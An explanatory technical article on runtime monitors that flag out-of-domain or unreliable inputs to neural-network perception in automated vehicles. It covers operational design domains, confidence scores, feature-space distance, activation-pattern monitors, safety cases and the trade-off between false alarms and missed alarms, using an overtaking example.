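# Runtime monitors in automated vehicles: how out-of-domain inputs shape manoeuvres, fallback and the safety case

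## Perception, planning and the safety case: what the reader needs first

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged, without a human supervising the road. It senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), and it usually uses neural networks to identify vehicles, people, lanes and free space in the sensor data. These networks can fail on inputs unlike their training data. Many designs therefore include a runtime monitor, which checks another component's inputs, internal states or outputs while the vehicle drives. When an input differs too much from what the monitor treats as normal, the monitor flags it, and the rest of the system can drive more cautiously, abandon a lane change or stop.

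A manufacturer can also cite the monitor as evidence when it argues to an authority that the vehicle is safe enough for the road. The strength of that evidence depends on every step from the monitor's flag to the car's movement, because a flag protects people only if it comes in time and changes how the car drives.

### From camera to steering

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets EU rules for approving fully automated vehicles, lists the parts of the "dynamic driving task" as steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other road users. Choosing the destination is not part of the task. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), classes small steering corrections and emergency braking as operational functions, and the decision whether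 to overtake as a tactical one.

Software usually does this work in a chain of steps. The perception function turns raw sensor data into objects, lanes and free space. The planner uses this output to choose a manoeuvre and a trajectory, and a controller converts the trajectory into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) divide perception into smaller steps. The camera forms an image, a pre-processing step removes noise or rounds the image's values, the neural network produces detections, and a post-processing step cleans up those detections. For instance, a network often draws several overlapping boxes around one car, and post-processing keeps the box with the highest score. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame and estimates speeds.

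In this arrangement, the planner receives the list of objects but not the image. If perception misses a car, the planner treats the lane as empty.

Suppose an automated car is following a lorry at 80 km/h on a dry motorway with two lanes in each direction. Its planner rates overtaking as the better option because the left lane appears free. The camera detector, a neural network that draws boxes around vehicles in the front and rear camera images, runs at 10 frames a second. A car may be approaching from behind in the left lane at 130 km/h. That is 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) faster, so it would gain about 1.4 metres per frame and close a 100-metre gap in a little over seven seconds. Pulling out takes several of those seconds. The tracker also needs more than two frames to establish that the other car is fast, because at 100 metres its image grows by only about 1.4 per cent per frame,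 which is less than a third of a pixel on a box 20 pixels wide.

Regulators have faced the same difficulty. UN Regulation No. 157 governs automated lane keeping. Amendments raised its top speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle regulations. A later supplement, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), limits regular lane changes to roads on which the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

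### The missing ground truth

During development, engineers can find the detector's errors by comparing its outputs with labels that people have added to the recorded images, but there are no such labels on the motorway. Cheng and colleagues point out that in many other systems, a checking program can read the state it needs directly. To verify that a tank stays below its pressure limit, for example, the program compares the gauge reading with the limit. In an automated vehicle, the perception function has to establish whether a car occupies the left lane, and the vehicle has no independent, reliable record against which to check the answer.

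Their list gives four ways the output can be wrong: the detector misses an object, reports a ghost object where there is none, assigns the wrong class, or gets the size wrong. In the overtaking example, a miss is the obvious danger, but a wrong size can do similar harm. A system with a single camera often has to infer distance from apparent size, so if the box is too small, the system places the approaching car too far back and overestimates the gap. A ghost object in the left lane only keeps the automated car behind the lorry, but one straight ahead could make it brake hard in front of following traffic.

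Whether an error matters also depends on what the automated car is doing. Failing to detect the other car, travelling at 130 km/h, has no consequence while the automated car stays behind the lorry, but can cause a collision once it starts to pull out. A hazardous misperception is an error that can lead to a collision in the current situation. A score on a set of labelled images cannot identify one without information about the manoeuvre.

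With no ground truth to consult, a monitor has to work from symptoms. Cheng and colleagues distinguish four approaches:

- redundancy, as when the radar returns an echo from a spot where the camera detector reports nothing;
- domain knowledge, such as the physical fact that a car cannot jump 30 metres sideways between two frames;
- consistency over time, which a vehicle violates if it is present in nine frames and gone in the tenth;
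- inspection of the network's own internal decision process, the one approach of the four that is specific to neural networks.

Each of them can mislead. Radar produces ghosts of its own, and a vehicle really can vanish from view behind a lorry.

Symptoms also take time to appear. Cheng and colleagues describe a perception module running at 10 frames a second that stops detecting an object at time t. The monitor detects the failure only at t + Δ, and the car then brakes fully. At 80 km/h, the car travels 11 metres during a delay of five frames, and if Δ is too large, even maximum braking cannot prevent the collision.

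### Where the system may drive, and who takes over

Engineers make the problem smaller by designing the system to drive only in a stated set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic), called its operational design domain (ODD). In its concept for a machine-readable ODD format, the standards body ASAM gives the example of a motorway chauffeur whose ODD covers only four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions, and the car behind the lorry has the same ODD.

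ASAM warns against confusing the ODD with the actual conditions around the car, which it calls the operational domain. If the ODD excludes rain and it starts to rain, the ODD stays the same and the car is now outside it. ASAM concedes that no practical ODD will cover everything that occurs on a road, and concludes that the boundaries must at least be clear, so that the system can start a fallback manoeuvre when it crosses one. Its list of user needs includes criteria that a development engineer can use to detect, while the car is driving, that it has left the ODD unintentionally.

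That detection can be wrong, for example when a briefly inaccurate position estimate makes a vehicle appear to have left its ODD. In such cases, the European Commission allows an automated valet parking trip to continue if the system then confirms that the vehicle is still inside the ODD.

The ODD is a written specification and may not match the recordings that make up the training data. Cheng and colleagues remark that, in practice, developers often formalise the ODD incompletely and leave the data set to define the rest implicitly. An out-of-distribution input is sensor data unlike the training data, whether or not the scene lies inside the ODD. On a dry motorway, a lorry whose polished steel tank reflects the traffic behind it is inside this car's ODD but may well be out of distribution. Rain is outside the ODD even if the training set contains thousands of rainy images. The term "out-of-domain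 flag" covers a signal of either kind, but the right reaction may differ. The car might only need to wait when it meets the strange lorry, whereas rain puts it outside the conditions in which anyone has argued that it is safe.

A person or system then has to take over. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, which matter here only because they determine who or what takes over. Up to Level 2, a human drives throughout, even if the car steers and brakes. The EU rules on driver assistance, published in EUR-Lex, accordingly allow only systems at Levels 3 to 5 to release the driver from the driving task.

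At Level 3 the human stops driving but must remain available as a "fallback-ready user". SAE's table of duties, which a law firm reprints in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, requires this person to respond in time to a request to intervene, react to relevant vehicle failures, and decide whether and how to bring the trip to a safe end. At Levels 4 and 5 the automated driving system takes on that last duty, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains. However, SAE's J3016 standard also allows some automated fallback at Level 3, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International.

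The safe end of a trip is called the minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a stable and stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The manoeuvre leading there is a minimal risk manoeuvre. A stopped car can still be in danger, for example if it is standing in the left lane just after a bend. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the guidance to the new UN rules, SAE International asks that systems aim for a safe location after leaving the ODD, whether or not they have a fallback user. The terminology is still changing, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a draft amendment that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

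### Broken parts and parts that work as built

Suppose the rear camera's connector comes loose and the approaching car disappears from the object list. This is a malfunction, because a component has stopped doing what its designers intended. The functional safety standard ISO 26262 covers hazards of this kind. Its remedies include self-tests, duplicate parts and a defined reaction to each fault.

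Now suppose the connector is fine, but low sun shines into the lens and the detector misses an object in the lane. The hardware works and the software runs as designed, but the detection method isn't good enough for this image. ISO 21448 addresses such functional insufficiencies under the title "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. The planner receives an empty lane in both cases, but a self-test detects only the connector fault.

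European law makes the same distinction under different names. The European Commission uses "functional safety" for hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, and "operational safety" for hazards that arise without a system fault, such as missed detections, fog, shadows, sunlight and foreseeable misuse.

The distinction between malfunctions and insufficiencies explains why monitors for neural networks are a separate subject. A network's parameters are normally fixed once training ends, so it repeats a wrong answer whenever it receives the same image, and quite possibly for similar images too. Running a second copy of the network on a second computer protects against a broken chip but not against errors caused by low sun, because both copies make the same mistake. Cheng and colleagues leave hardware faults to ISO 26262 as outside their scope, though they note some evidence that such faults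 can alter a network's predictions. A monitor that looks for odd outputs might therefore catch a few malfunctions, but it is mainly meant to detect insufficiencies.

### Four responses to a flag

Suppose a monitor raises a flag while the car is still behind the lorry. The system can respond in four ways, alone or in combination:

- Carry on with wider margins: the car keeps driving but leaves more distance, to allow for errors in what perception reports.
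- Restrict a manoeuvre: the planner loses the option of overtaking until the flag clears.
- Fall back: a human or a second system takes over, or the car brings itself to a stop.
- Record: the car drives on unchanged and stores the data for engineers to examine later.

The European Commission's term "control strategy" covers much of the same range, from a temporary cut in maximum speed to a minimal risk manoeuvre. These responses have very different consequences. Staying behind a lorry might delay the journey by a minute, but stopping on a motorway exposes the passengers and everyone behind them to a new danger. A system that stopped there for every unusual lorry would also have poor availability, meaning the share of time it can drive without restriction or fallback.

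### Claim, argument, evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case and a safety management system, which is the manufacturer's internal organisation for handling risk. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on these two elements, and on monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service, than on strict tests with a pass mark. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026),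 by the law firm Sidley, likewise contrasts the safety case with a single performance threshold. When no fixed test decides whether a system is safe enough, the decision depends heavily on the quality of the argument.

In its simplest form the argument fits into three boxes.

| Box | Content for the overtaking example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within its ODD, the car does not pull out in front of a faster vehicle that has too little room to brake. |
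| Argument | The detector finds approaching vehicles early enough. When it fails, the monitor raises a flag before the lane change begins, and the planner drops overtaking. Cases in which detector and monitor both fail are rare enough to accept. |
| Evidence | Detection rates by distance on labelled recordings; the share of detector errors for which the monitor raised a flag in time; track tests in which the planner received a flag and stayed in its lane. |

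A real safety case contains many such claims, and the broad ones rest on narrower ones. The broadest is something like the European Commission's standard, the absence of "unreasonable risk". Risk is unreasonable under this standard if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. Monitors are relevant to the narrower claims. In its approval form, the Commission asks the manufacturer to explain which design provisions keep operation safe under faults, under disturbances and in conditions beyond the ODD.

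The middle box needs the most scrutiny. Detection rates measured at noon are weak evidence of performance at dusk, though a dry motorway at dusk may lie within the ODD. The last sentence of the argument is even harder to support. Suppose the detector misses one approaching car in 1,000 and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those misses in a test set. One car in 10,000 then appears to get past both. That figure holds on the road only if the monitor does as well on the misses that occur there. If low sun causes the detector to miss cars and also keeps the monitor from raising an alert, the true figure for sunny evenings is close to one in 1,000 or worse.

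## What an out-of-domain flag states and how it is computed

A flag in the car behind the lorry may mean that the scene lies outside the ODD, that the image is unlike the training data, or that the network's output is wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that researchers tend to use "out-of-distribution" both for unfamiliar images and for images on which the network fails. A planner that treats the two as the same could brake for a lorry that is unfamiliar but harmless, and keep driving when the network's output is wrong.

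### Three meanings and four scenes

The first meaning concerns whether the scene fits the written ODD, and the second concerns how it compares with the training recordings. Whether an output is wrong depends on the particular trained network and on what is actually on the road.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, put the difference into formulas. Let f be the network, x an input and Ω(x) the correct answer for that input. The network's scope is the set of inputs on which it is right:

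D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

A perfect error monitor returns 0 for every input in D_f, the set of inputs that the network f handles correctly, and 1 for every other input. A perfect out-of-distribution monitor does the same for D_ID, the set of inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. D_ID does not depend on f, so replacing f with a different network trained on the same images changes D_f but not D_ID. Guérin and colleagues call inputs outside D_f "out of model scope" and argue that researchers only wanted out-of-distribution detection as a stand-in for finding them.

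The table lists the shiny lorry and the rain from the motorway example alongside two new scenes. The scenes involve different cars because the motorway car's ODD excludes snow.

| Scene | Outside the ODD? | Out of distribution? | Output wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow, which the ODD permits; all training images date from summer | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| An ordinary street at noon, like thousands in the training set; the detector misses a pedestrian | No | No | Yes |
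| A lorry with a mirror-bright tank, which the detector finds | No | Yes | No |
| Rain, which the ODD excludes; the training set has thousands of rainy images | Yes | No | Probably not |

The missed pedestrian is the worst of these, since even a perfect out-of-distribution monitor would let the error through. Such errors are common. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) cites a mean intersection over union (IoU) of 84.5 per cent for the best network on Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes, although the test images resemble the training images. IoU is the overlap between the predicted and labelled areas, divided by the total area that the two cover. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that the training set itself often contains images that the network gets wrong. A monitor that treats the whole training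 set as normal will therefore accept some errors, and Guérin and colleagues found that monitors improved when they removed the misclassified training images first.

With the shiny lorry, the flag is a false alarm. The image is unusual, but perception worked, so the car loses some availability with no benefit. In the snow, the flag's usefulness depends on how well this network handles a white road.

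"Unlike the training data" has no sharp boundary either. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small test photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, then 55.2, then 37.9. The step at which the pictures count as out of distribution is a matter of choice. Ferreira and colleagues separate kinds of unfamiliarity, which helps a little. A dog crossing the road is a novelty if the network has no class for dogs, so no answer it can give is right. Snow, fog and sensor noise change how familiar things look. An overturned lorry, or a pedestrian in a winter coat when all the training images show summer clothes, is a known kind of object with unusual attributes. Some of the techniques below catch one of these kinds and miss another.

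### Whose domain is it?

Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object to describing a neural network's domain in human terms. A simple sensor can show when a physical component is outside its stated temperature range. But a network processes arrays of numbers, and the limits of what it handles well need not match the categories engineers use to write an ODD, such as road layout, weather and other road users. They give the example of a photograph of street art on a building, which the object detector YOLOv5 labels as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test vehicle kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. They argue that adding detail to the ODD will at best cover a few more cases and may create false confidence.

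They would rather probe the trained network to find out where it works, though they are unsure how feasible this is. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe one attempt in that direction. Researchers treat a trained controller as a black box, run it through many simulated situations, and fit a decision tree that predicts from observable conditions when the controller will misbehave. They run more simulations wherever the tree's predictions are wrong.

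Dario and colleagues respond to this fragmentation by keeping every kind of monitor. Their scheme treats a breach of the ODD, an unfamiliar input inside the ODD and an input that the model cannot handle as separate threats, each with its own type of monitor. Their test case is runway detection during landing, not driving. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), also from aviation, proposes that the system discard a prediction if the features on which the output is known to rely are missing from the network's internal representation, regardless of how normal the image looks or how confident the output is.

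A passed ODD check is poor evidence that the network works, as Ryan and McDermid argue, so the car needs checks on its networks even in perfect weather. It also needs the ODD check, because an ODD covers more than the network. Even if the detector performs perfectly in the rain, rain lengthens the braking distance and violates the dry-road assumption in the safety argument for the motorway car.

### Checking the ODD's attributes

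The most direct monitor compares each attribute of the ODD separately with a measurement. For the motorway car, the road type can come from a map and a position estimate, the weather from a rain sensor, and the light level from the camera's brightness and exposure. If any value falls outside its permitted range, the monitor raises a flag. Dario and colleagues distinguish attributes of the system and its surroundings, such as position, speed and weather, from attributes of the image, such as brightness, contrast and visible elements.

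Classical image processing can compute many image attributes without a neural network. According to Ferreira and colleagues, it works well for defective sensors and changes in lighting and weather, and engineers have used it to find water droplets in driving images. It works poorly for an overturned lorry, because the image's brightness, contrast and noise may all be normal.

A flag of this kind is easy to interpret because it comes with the name of the violated attribute. But developers often formalise the ODD incompletely, so some scenes that they would have excluded, had they thought of them, satisfy every attribute on the list. The specification may also mention conditions, perhaps a thin film of ice, that no sensor on the car can observe. So although a correctly measured violation is strong evidence that the car has left its ODD, the absence of violations is much weaker evidence that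 the car is still inside it.

### Confidence scores and why they mislead

A classifier already produces something that looks like a measure of doubt. Its last layer gives one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores x₁, x₂, … into positive numbers that add up to 1:

σᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Softmax converts scores of 6, 1 and 1 for car, lorry and motorcycle into 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007. The largest value is not necessarily the probability that the object is a car, though a monitor may treat it as one and raise a flag when it is low.

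However, softmax divides a total of 1 among the network's classes and leaves no share for "none of these". If the input is a dog and the network has no class for dogs, some wrong class still gets the largest share. The exponential also magnifies differences between scores, so that share can easily be close to 1. Cheng and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing, about 4,000 of which received a top value between 0.95 and 1. *Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) reports a test on handwritten digits rotated by up to 90 degrees, in which the network's performance dropped by over 90 per cent but its confidence by only 14 per cent.

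A simple fix is to divide all scores by a constant T, the "temperature", before applying softmax. With T = 3, the scores 6, 1 and 1 give a top value of 0.73 instead of 0.987, and the closer scores 4, 1 and 1 give 0.58 instead of 0.91. The top values are now further apart, and a cut-off at 0.6 keeps the first object and flags the second. With the same settings, Cheng and colleagues filtered out a large part of the clothing pictures while maintaining performance on digits. They criticise their own test because clothing was the only kind of unfamiliar picture in it.

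Vogt and colleagues, who work for the car-parts supplier ZF, measure doubt differently. They use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's neurons, and run the network several times on the same image. If it keeps giving the same answer with different neurons missing, the uncertainty is low. Their network performs semantic segmentation, which means that it assigns a class such as road, car or sky to each pixel. For each pixel they count the votes vᵢ that each class received in n runs, and compute

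u = 1 − exp(v_max / n) / Σᵢ exp(vᵢ / n)

where the sum covers only classes with at least one vote. Five votes for road give u = 0. Four votes for road and one for pavement give 0.35.

The paper's experiment on BDD10K, a set of varied driving images, is close to the case of permitted snow. Networks trained only on clear-weather or only on daytime images were tested on snow, rain, dawn and night. Across the images, the rank correlation between uncertainty and actual error was 0.66 for snow, 0.71 for rain, 0.68 for dawn and 0.77 for night. That is good enough to rank conditions by difficulty, but individual images can still have a large error and a low uncertainty. The paper's statement that the approach "guarantees expected model performance" therefore goes well beyond its data.

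Several runs per image also take computing time, which is limited in a car. Vogt and colleagues therefore do one run on each of several consecutive frames. At 30 frames a second, a window of three frames raised the average uncertainty from 0.022 to 0.033, because the picture changes a little between frames. A window of nine frames raised it to 0.065, so the method partly measures how fast the scene is moving.

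### Distance in feature space

Other monitors use the values inside the network. For each image, a hidden layer produces a list of numbers, which engineers treat as a point in "feature space". Familiar images should land near one another, and unfamiliar images should land farther from them.

For a single neuron, the natural measure is how many standard deviations its value is from its average, z = (value − μ) / σ. If the values follow a bell curve, about 99.7 per cent of them lie within three standard deviations. Cheng and colleagues recommend the more cautious Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution but guarantees only 89 per cent within that range.

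Looking at neurons one by one also misses how they move together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. If h(x) is the list of neuron values for image x, μ the average list over the training images, and S the covariance matrix (a table of how strongly each pair of neurons varies together), the distance is

d(x) = √[ (h(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h(x) − μ) ]

Suppose two neurons each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they almost always rise and fall together. An image that gives the values 1.5 and 1.5 is ordinary, and its distance is 1.5. An image that gives 1.5 and −1.5 has a distance of 6.7 because it breaks the pattern, even though each value alone is only 1.5 standard deviations from its average. Monitors for classifiers usually compute a separate average for each class and measure the distance to the class the network predicts.

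In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínskỳ and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler, related method on a detector trained on Cityscapes. They used 500 training images to compute the normal range of each neuron in a late layer. For a new image, the monitor counts the neurons outside their range, computes the share of 100 calibration images with at least as many such neurons, and raises a flag if that share is 5 per cent or lower.

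The monitor flagged 3 or 6 of 100 new Cityscapes images, depending on the layer, and all 100 images from KITTI, another data set that shows driving in a German city. Hashemi and colleagues count the KITTI flags as correct because the images come from a different source, but do not show that the detector performed badly on them. Random noise barely visible to a person made the detector miss many objects, though it still found large ones, yet the monitor flagged only 7 or 9 of 100 noisy images. These results suggest that the flag is a poor guide to whether the detector will find the objects in an image.

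### Rejecting single pixels

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to each pixel of a segmentation result. For three networks trained on Cityscapes, they collected up to a million correctly classified pixels per class and computed the average and covariance of the network's 19 class outputs. They therefore measured distance in the network's output, not in a hidden layer. They rejected every pixel that lay too far from the class the network had assigned to it.

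Rejecting predictions reduces coverage in order to reduce risk. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that keep a prediction, and risk is 1 minus the IoU of those pixels. Henriksson and colleagues set a hypothetical safety requirement of at most 15 per cent risk with at least 50 per cent coverage. The table gives the coverage left when risk is reduced to 15 per cent.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab with MobileNet | DeepLab with ResNet |
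|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation set | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, validation set (Karlsruhe) | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K (United States) | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.6% |

On the American images, the networks reach the permitted risk only by rejecting more than 99 per cent of the pixels. According to the paper's abstract, rejection can drastically reduce risk even on unseen data sets, but it lowers coverage. That finding is useful for Karlsruhe, but a planner cannot use an image that has lost almost all its pixels. With PSPNet, stricter thresholds even raised the risk on several data sets, which means the monitor was discarding correct pixels and keeping wrong ones.

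Real performance may be worse than the table shows, because Henriksson and colleagues fitted the range of thresholds to each image separately, which they call infeasible for online use. But some of the measured errors may come largely from differences between the data sets rather than from the road scenes. The cameras and labelling rules differ, and A2D2 splits some classes more finely than Cityscapes does. Henriksson and colleagues also warn that rejecting a prediction does not remove the danger. A pedestrian is still there after the rejection, which only signals that the car should proceed with caution.

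### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from that list. Engineers train it on the same images as the detector, so it learns to rebuild similar images well and, they hope, others badly. The monitor computes the difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x̂, for instance as the sum of squared pixel differences ‖x − x̂‖², and raises a flag when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. Ferreira and colleagues report that researchers have used this family of methods in simulation to anticipate a vehicle's misbehaviour in changed weather.

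Because an autoencoder learns from images, it is more likely than a brightness check to flag an overturned lorry. However, it is a separate network from the detector, and two networks trained on the same images may learn different features. The autoencoder may accurately reconstruct a scene that the detector cannot handle, or fail to reconstruct a mirror-bright tank that the detector finds easily. Cheng and colleagues describe one design that reduces this mismatch by reconstructing the image from the classifier's own internal features. A small additional network then combines the reconstruction error with those features and the softmax values. This network must be trained on examples of out-of-distribution images, and nobody can collect examples of every kind.

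### Stored activation patterns

In many networks, a neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor that records only whether each neuron is on or off. It works as follows:

1. After training, engineers run the training images through the network once more.
2. For each correctly classified image, the program writes down a 1 for every active neuron in a chosen late layer and a 0 for every inactive one. It stores this pattern under the image's class.
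3. The program enlarges each class's collection with all patterns within a chosen Hamming distance γ, which is the number of positions in which two patterns differ.
4. On the road, the monitor looks up the current pattern in the collection for the predicted class, and raises a flag if it is missing.

With three neurons there are eight possible patterns. Suppose the training images of cars produced only the pattern 001. At γ = 1, the collection also includes 101, 011 and 000, each of which differs from 001 in one position. A new object that the network classifies as a car produces the neuron values 0, 1.7 and 0.4, so its pattern is 011 and the monitor raises no flag. Another produces 2.1, 0.9 and 0, which gives 110. That differs from 001 in all three positions, so the monitor raises a flag. At γ = 2 the collection holds seven of the eight patterns, and at γ = 3 it holds all of them, so the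 monitor never raises a flag.

The 2018 results are old and come from small networks, but they show the same trade-off. For German traffic signs, the monitor covered only the stop sign and a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer. With exact matching, it flagged 32.92 per cent of the images, and the network had misclassified 10.13 per cent of those. At distance 3, it flagged only 4.58 per cent, but the network had misclassified 54.54 per cent of those, so a flag was a much stronger sign of an error. These percentages are consistent with as few as 11 flags among 240 images at distance 3, 6 of them on misclassified images. If those were the counts, one image more or less would change the 54.54 per cent figure by several points.

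A monitor can also miss many errors even when a high share of its flags are justified. In the experiment on handwritten digits, the monitor flagged 0.6 per cent of the images at distance 2, and the network had misclassified 31.66 per cent of those. The network misclassified 1.19 per cent of all images. Per 10,000 images, that is 60 flags and 119 errors, of which the monitor caught 19. With exact matching, it would have caught 82 errors but raised 766 flags.

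Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka stress that a flag always means the pattern was absent from the stored collection, with no statistics involved. They expect this certainty to make certification easier, but it concerns only the training data. Even at the strictest useful setting for stop signs, the network had classified nearly half the flagged images correctly.

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, tested the idea on a laboratory race track, where tiny changes in daylight triggered flags. To prevent this, he calculates, for each training image, how far every neuron's value could move if the input changed by up to a small amount Δ. If a neuron could end up either on or off, the monitor accepts both, so an input within Δ of a training image provably never raises a flag. False alarms inside the ODD fell from 0.62 to 0.125 per cent, while the detection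 of darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same.

A related monitor stores the smallest and largest value that each neuron took during training, and raises a flag when any neuron leaves its interval. Cheng and colleagues explain in their tutorial how this can support a safety proof. Engineers use a verification program to show that no combination of values inside the intervals leads the remaining layers to an unsafe output. On the road, the absence of a flag means that the values are inside the intervals and the proof applies. The proof starts in the middle of the network, so it does not cover how the earlier layers processed the image.

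### Frame, object or region

A planner also needs information about which part of the scene a flag refers to. ODD checks describe the car's whole situation. The monitor of Hashemi and colleagues gives one result per frame. They dropped per-class averages because a street image contains many objects and a pedestrian influences only a small fraction of the neurons.

A single uncertainty score for the whole frame can miss a small object. Vogt and colleagues compute uncertainty per pixel but then average it over the image. An approaching car that measures 20 by 20 pixels fills 400 of the 921,600 pixels in a 1,280 by 720 image. Even if the uncertainty of all 400 jumped from 0 to 1, the average would rise by only 0.0004, compared with the 0.022 that Vogt and colleagues measured on ordinary driving video. The per-pixel map, before averaging, would show the car clearly.

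An activation pattern belongs to one classification, and so to one object if the network classifies objects one at a time. Another object-level method in the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues divides the image into regions and records where labelled objects appeared in training and how large they were. It raises a flag if, for example, a lorry-sized box appears in a region where the training data showed only small, distant vehicles. Neither method can flag an object that the detector misses. If the detector misses a car in the left lane, only a flag on the frame or region, or a comparison with earlier frames in which the car was detected, can help.

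If the monitor flags the part of the rear camera's image that shows the left lane behind the car, the car has a reason not to overtake the lorry ahead, but no reason to change anything else. A flag on a patch of sky requires no change at all. If the monitor can only flag the whole frame, the planner has to treat everything the rear camera covers as unreliable. The car can still follow the lorry, which the front sensors observe, but it no longer has evidence that the left lane is free.

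## How far a flag can be trusted: missed alarms, false alarms and delay

Suppose the monitor in the car behind the lorry checks only the part of the rear camera's image that shows the left lane. A missed alarm occurs when the detector misses an approaching car and the monitor raises no flag or raises it too late. A false alarm occurs when the monitor raises a flag even though the detector is right that the lane is empty. A monitor's recall is the share of errors that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that fall on real errors. Both are easy to compute on a labelled test set, but neither measures how much safer the car is or how often it will hold back unnecessarily.

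### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures closer to what a vehicle needs. Safety gain is the benefit of adding the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains with it in place, and availability cost is the performance the system loses because of the monitor.

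Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, use a simple version with two scores per image. The safety score S is 0 if perception made an error and the monitor raised no flag, and 1 otherwise. The mission score M is 0 if perception was right and the monitor raised a flag, and 1 otherwise. Over n images:

safety gain = (1/n) Σ [ S(with monitor) − S(without monitor) ]

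residual hazard = (1/n) Σ [ S(perfect perception) − S(with monitor) ]

availability cost = (1/n) Σ [ M(without monitor) − M(with monitor) ]

Since every score is 0 or 1, each sum is a count. Safety gain is the number of flagged errors divided by n, residual hazard is the number of unflagged errors divided by n, and availability cost is the number of false alarms divided by n. Safety gain and residual hazard therefore add up to the share of images with an error, so two monitors tested on the same images must have the same total.

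The result depends on what the evaluator counts as an error, which could be any missed object or only a miss that would lead to a collision. Guerin and colleagues see an advantage in having to state such assumptions, because engineers can then check them against the requirements for the whole system. The formulas also assume that a flagged error is harmless, which is true only if the planner reacts correctly and in time.

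### Why most flags can be wrong

Take again a detector that makes an error in 1 of 1,000 cases and a monitor that catches 90 per cent of the errors, and suppose that the monitor also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the cases without an error. In 100,000 cases there are 100 errors, of which the monitor flags 90. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 correct cases. Of 1,089 flags, only 90 are right:

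P(error | flag) = (0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.083

So about 8 per cent of the flags are correct, even though the monitor's missed-alarm and false-alarm rates both look good. Its safety gain is 0.0009, its residual hazard 0.0001 and its availability cost 0.01.

Whether 8 per cent is good enough depends on how the vehicle responds to a flag. There are about eleven false alarms for every justified flag, so a response is worthwhile only if it prevents more than eleven times as much harm when the flag is justified as it causes when the flag is false. Staying behind the lorry for another few seconds probably meets that condition, but stopping on the motorway probably does not.

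The figure also changes with the conditions. If the same detector made errors in 1 of 10 cases in heavy glare, and the monitor's two rates stayed the same, 91 per cent of the flags would be right. A test set full of difficult images therefore makes a monitor's flags look more reliable than they would be on an ordinary drive.

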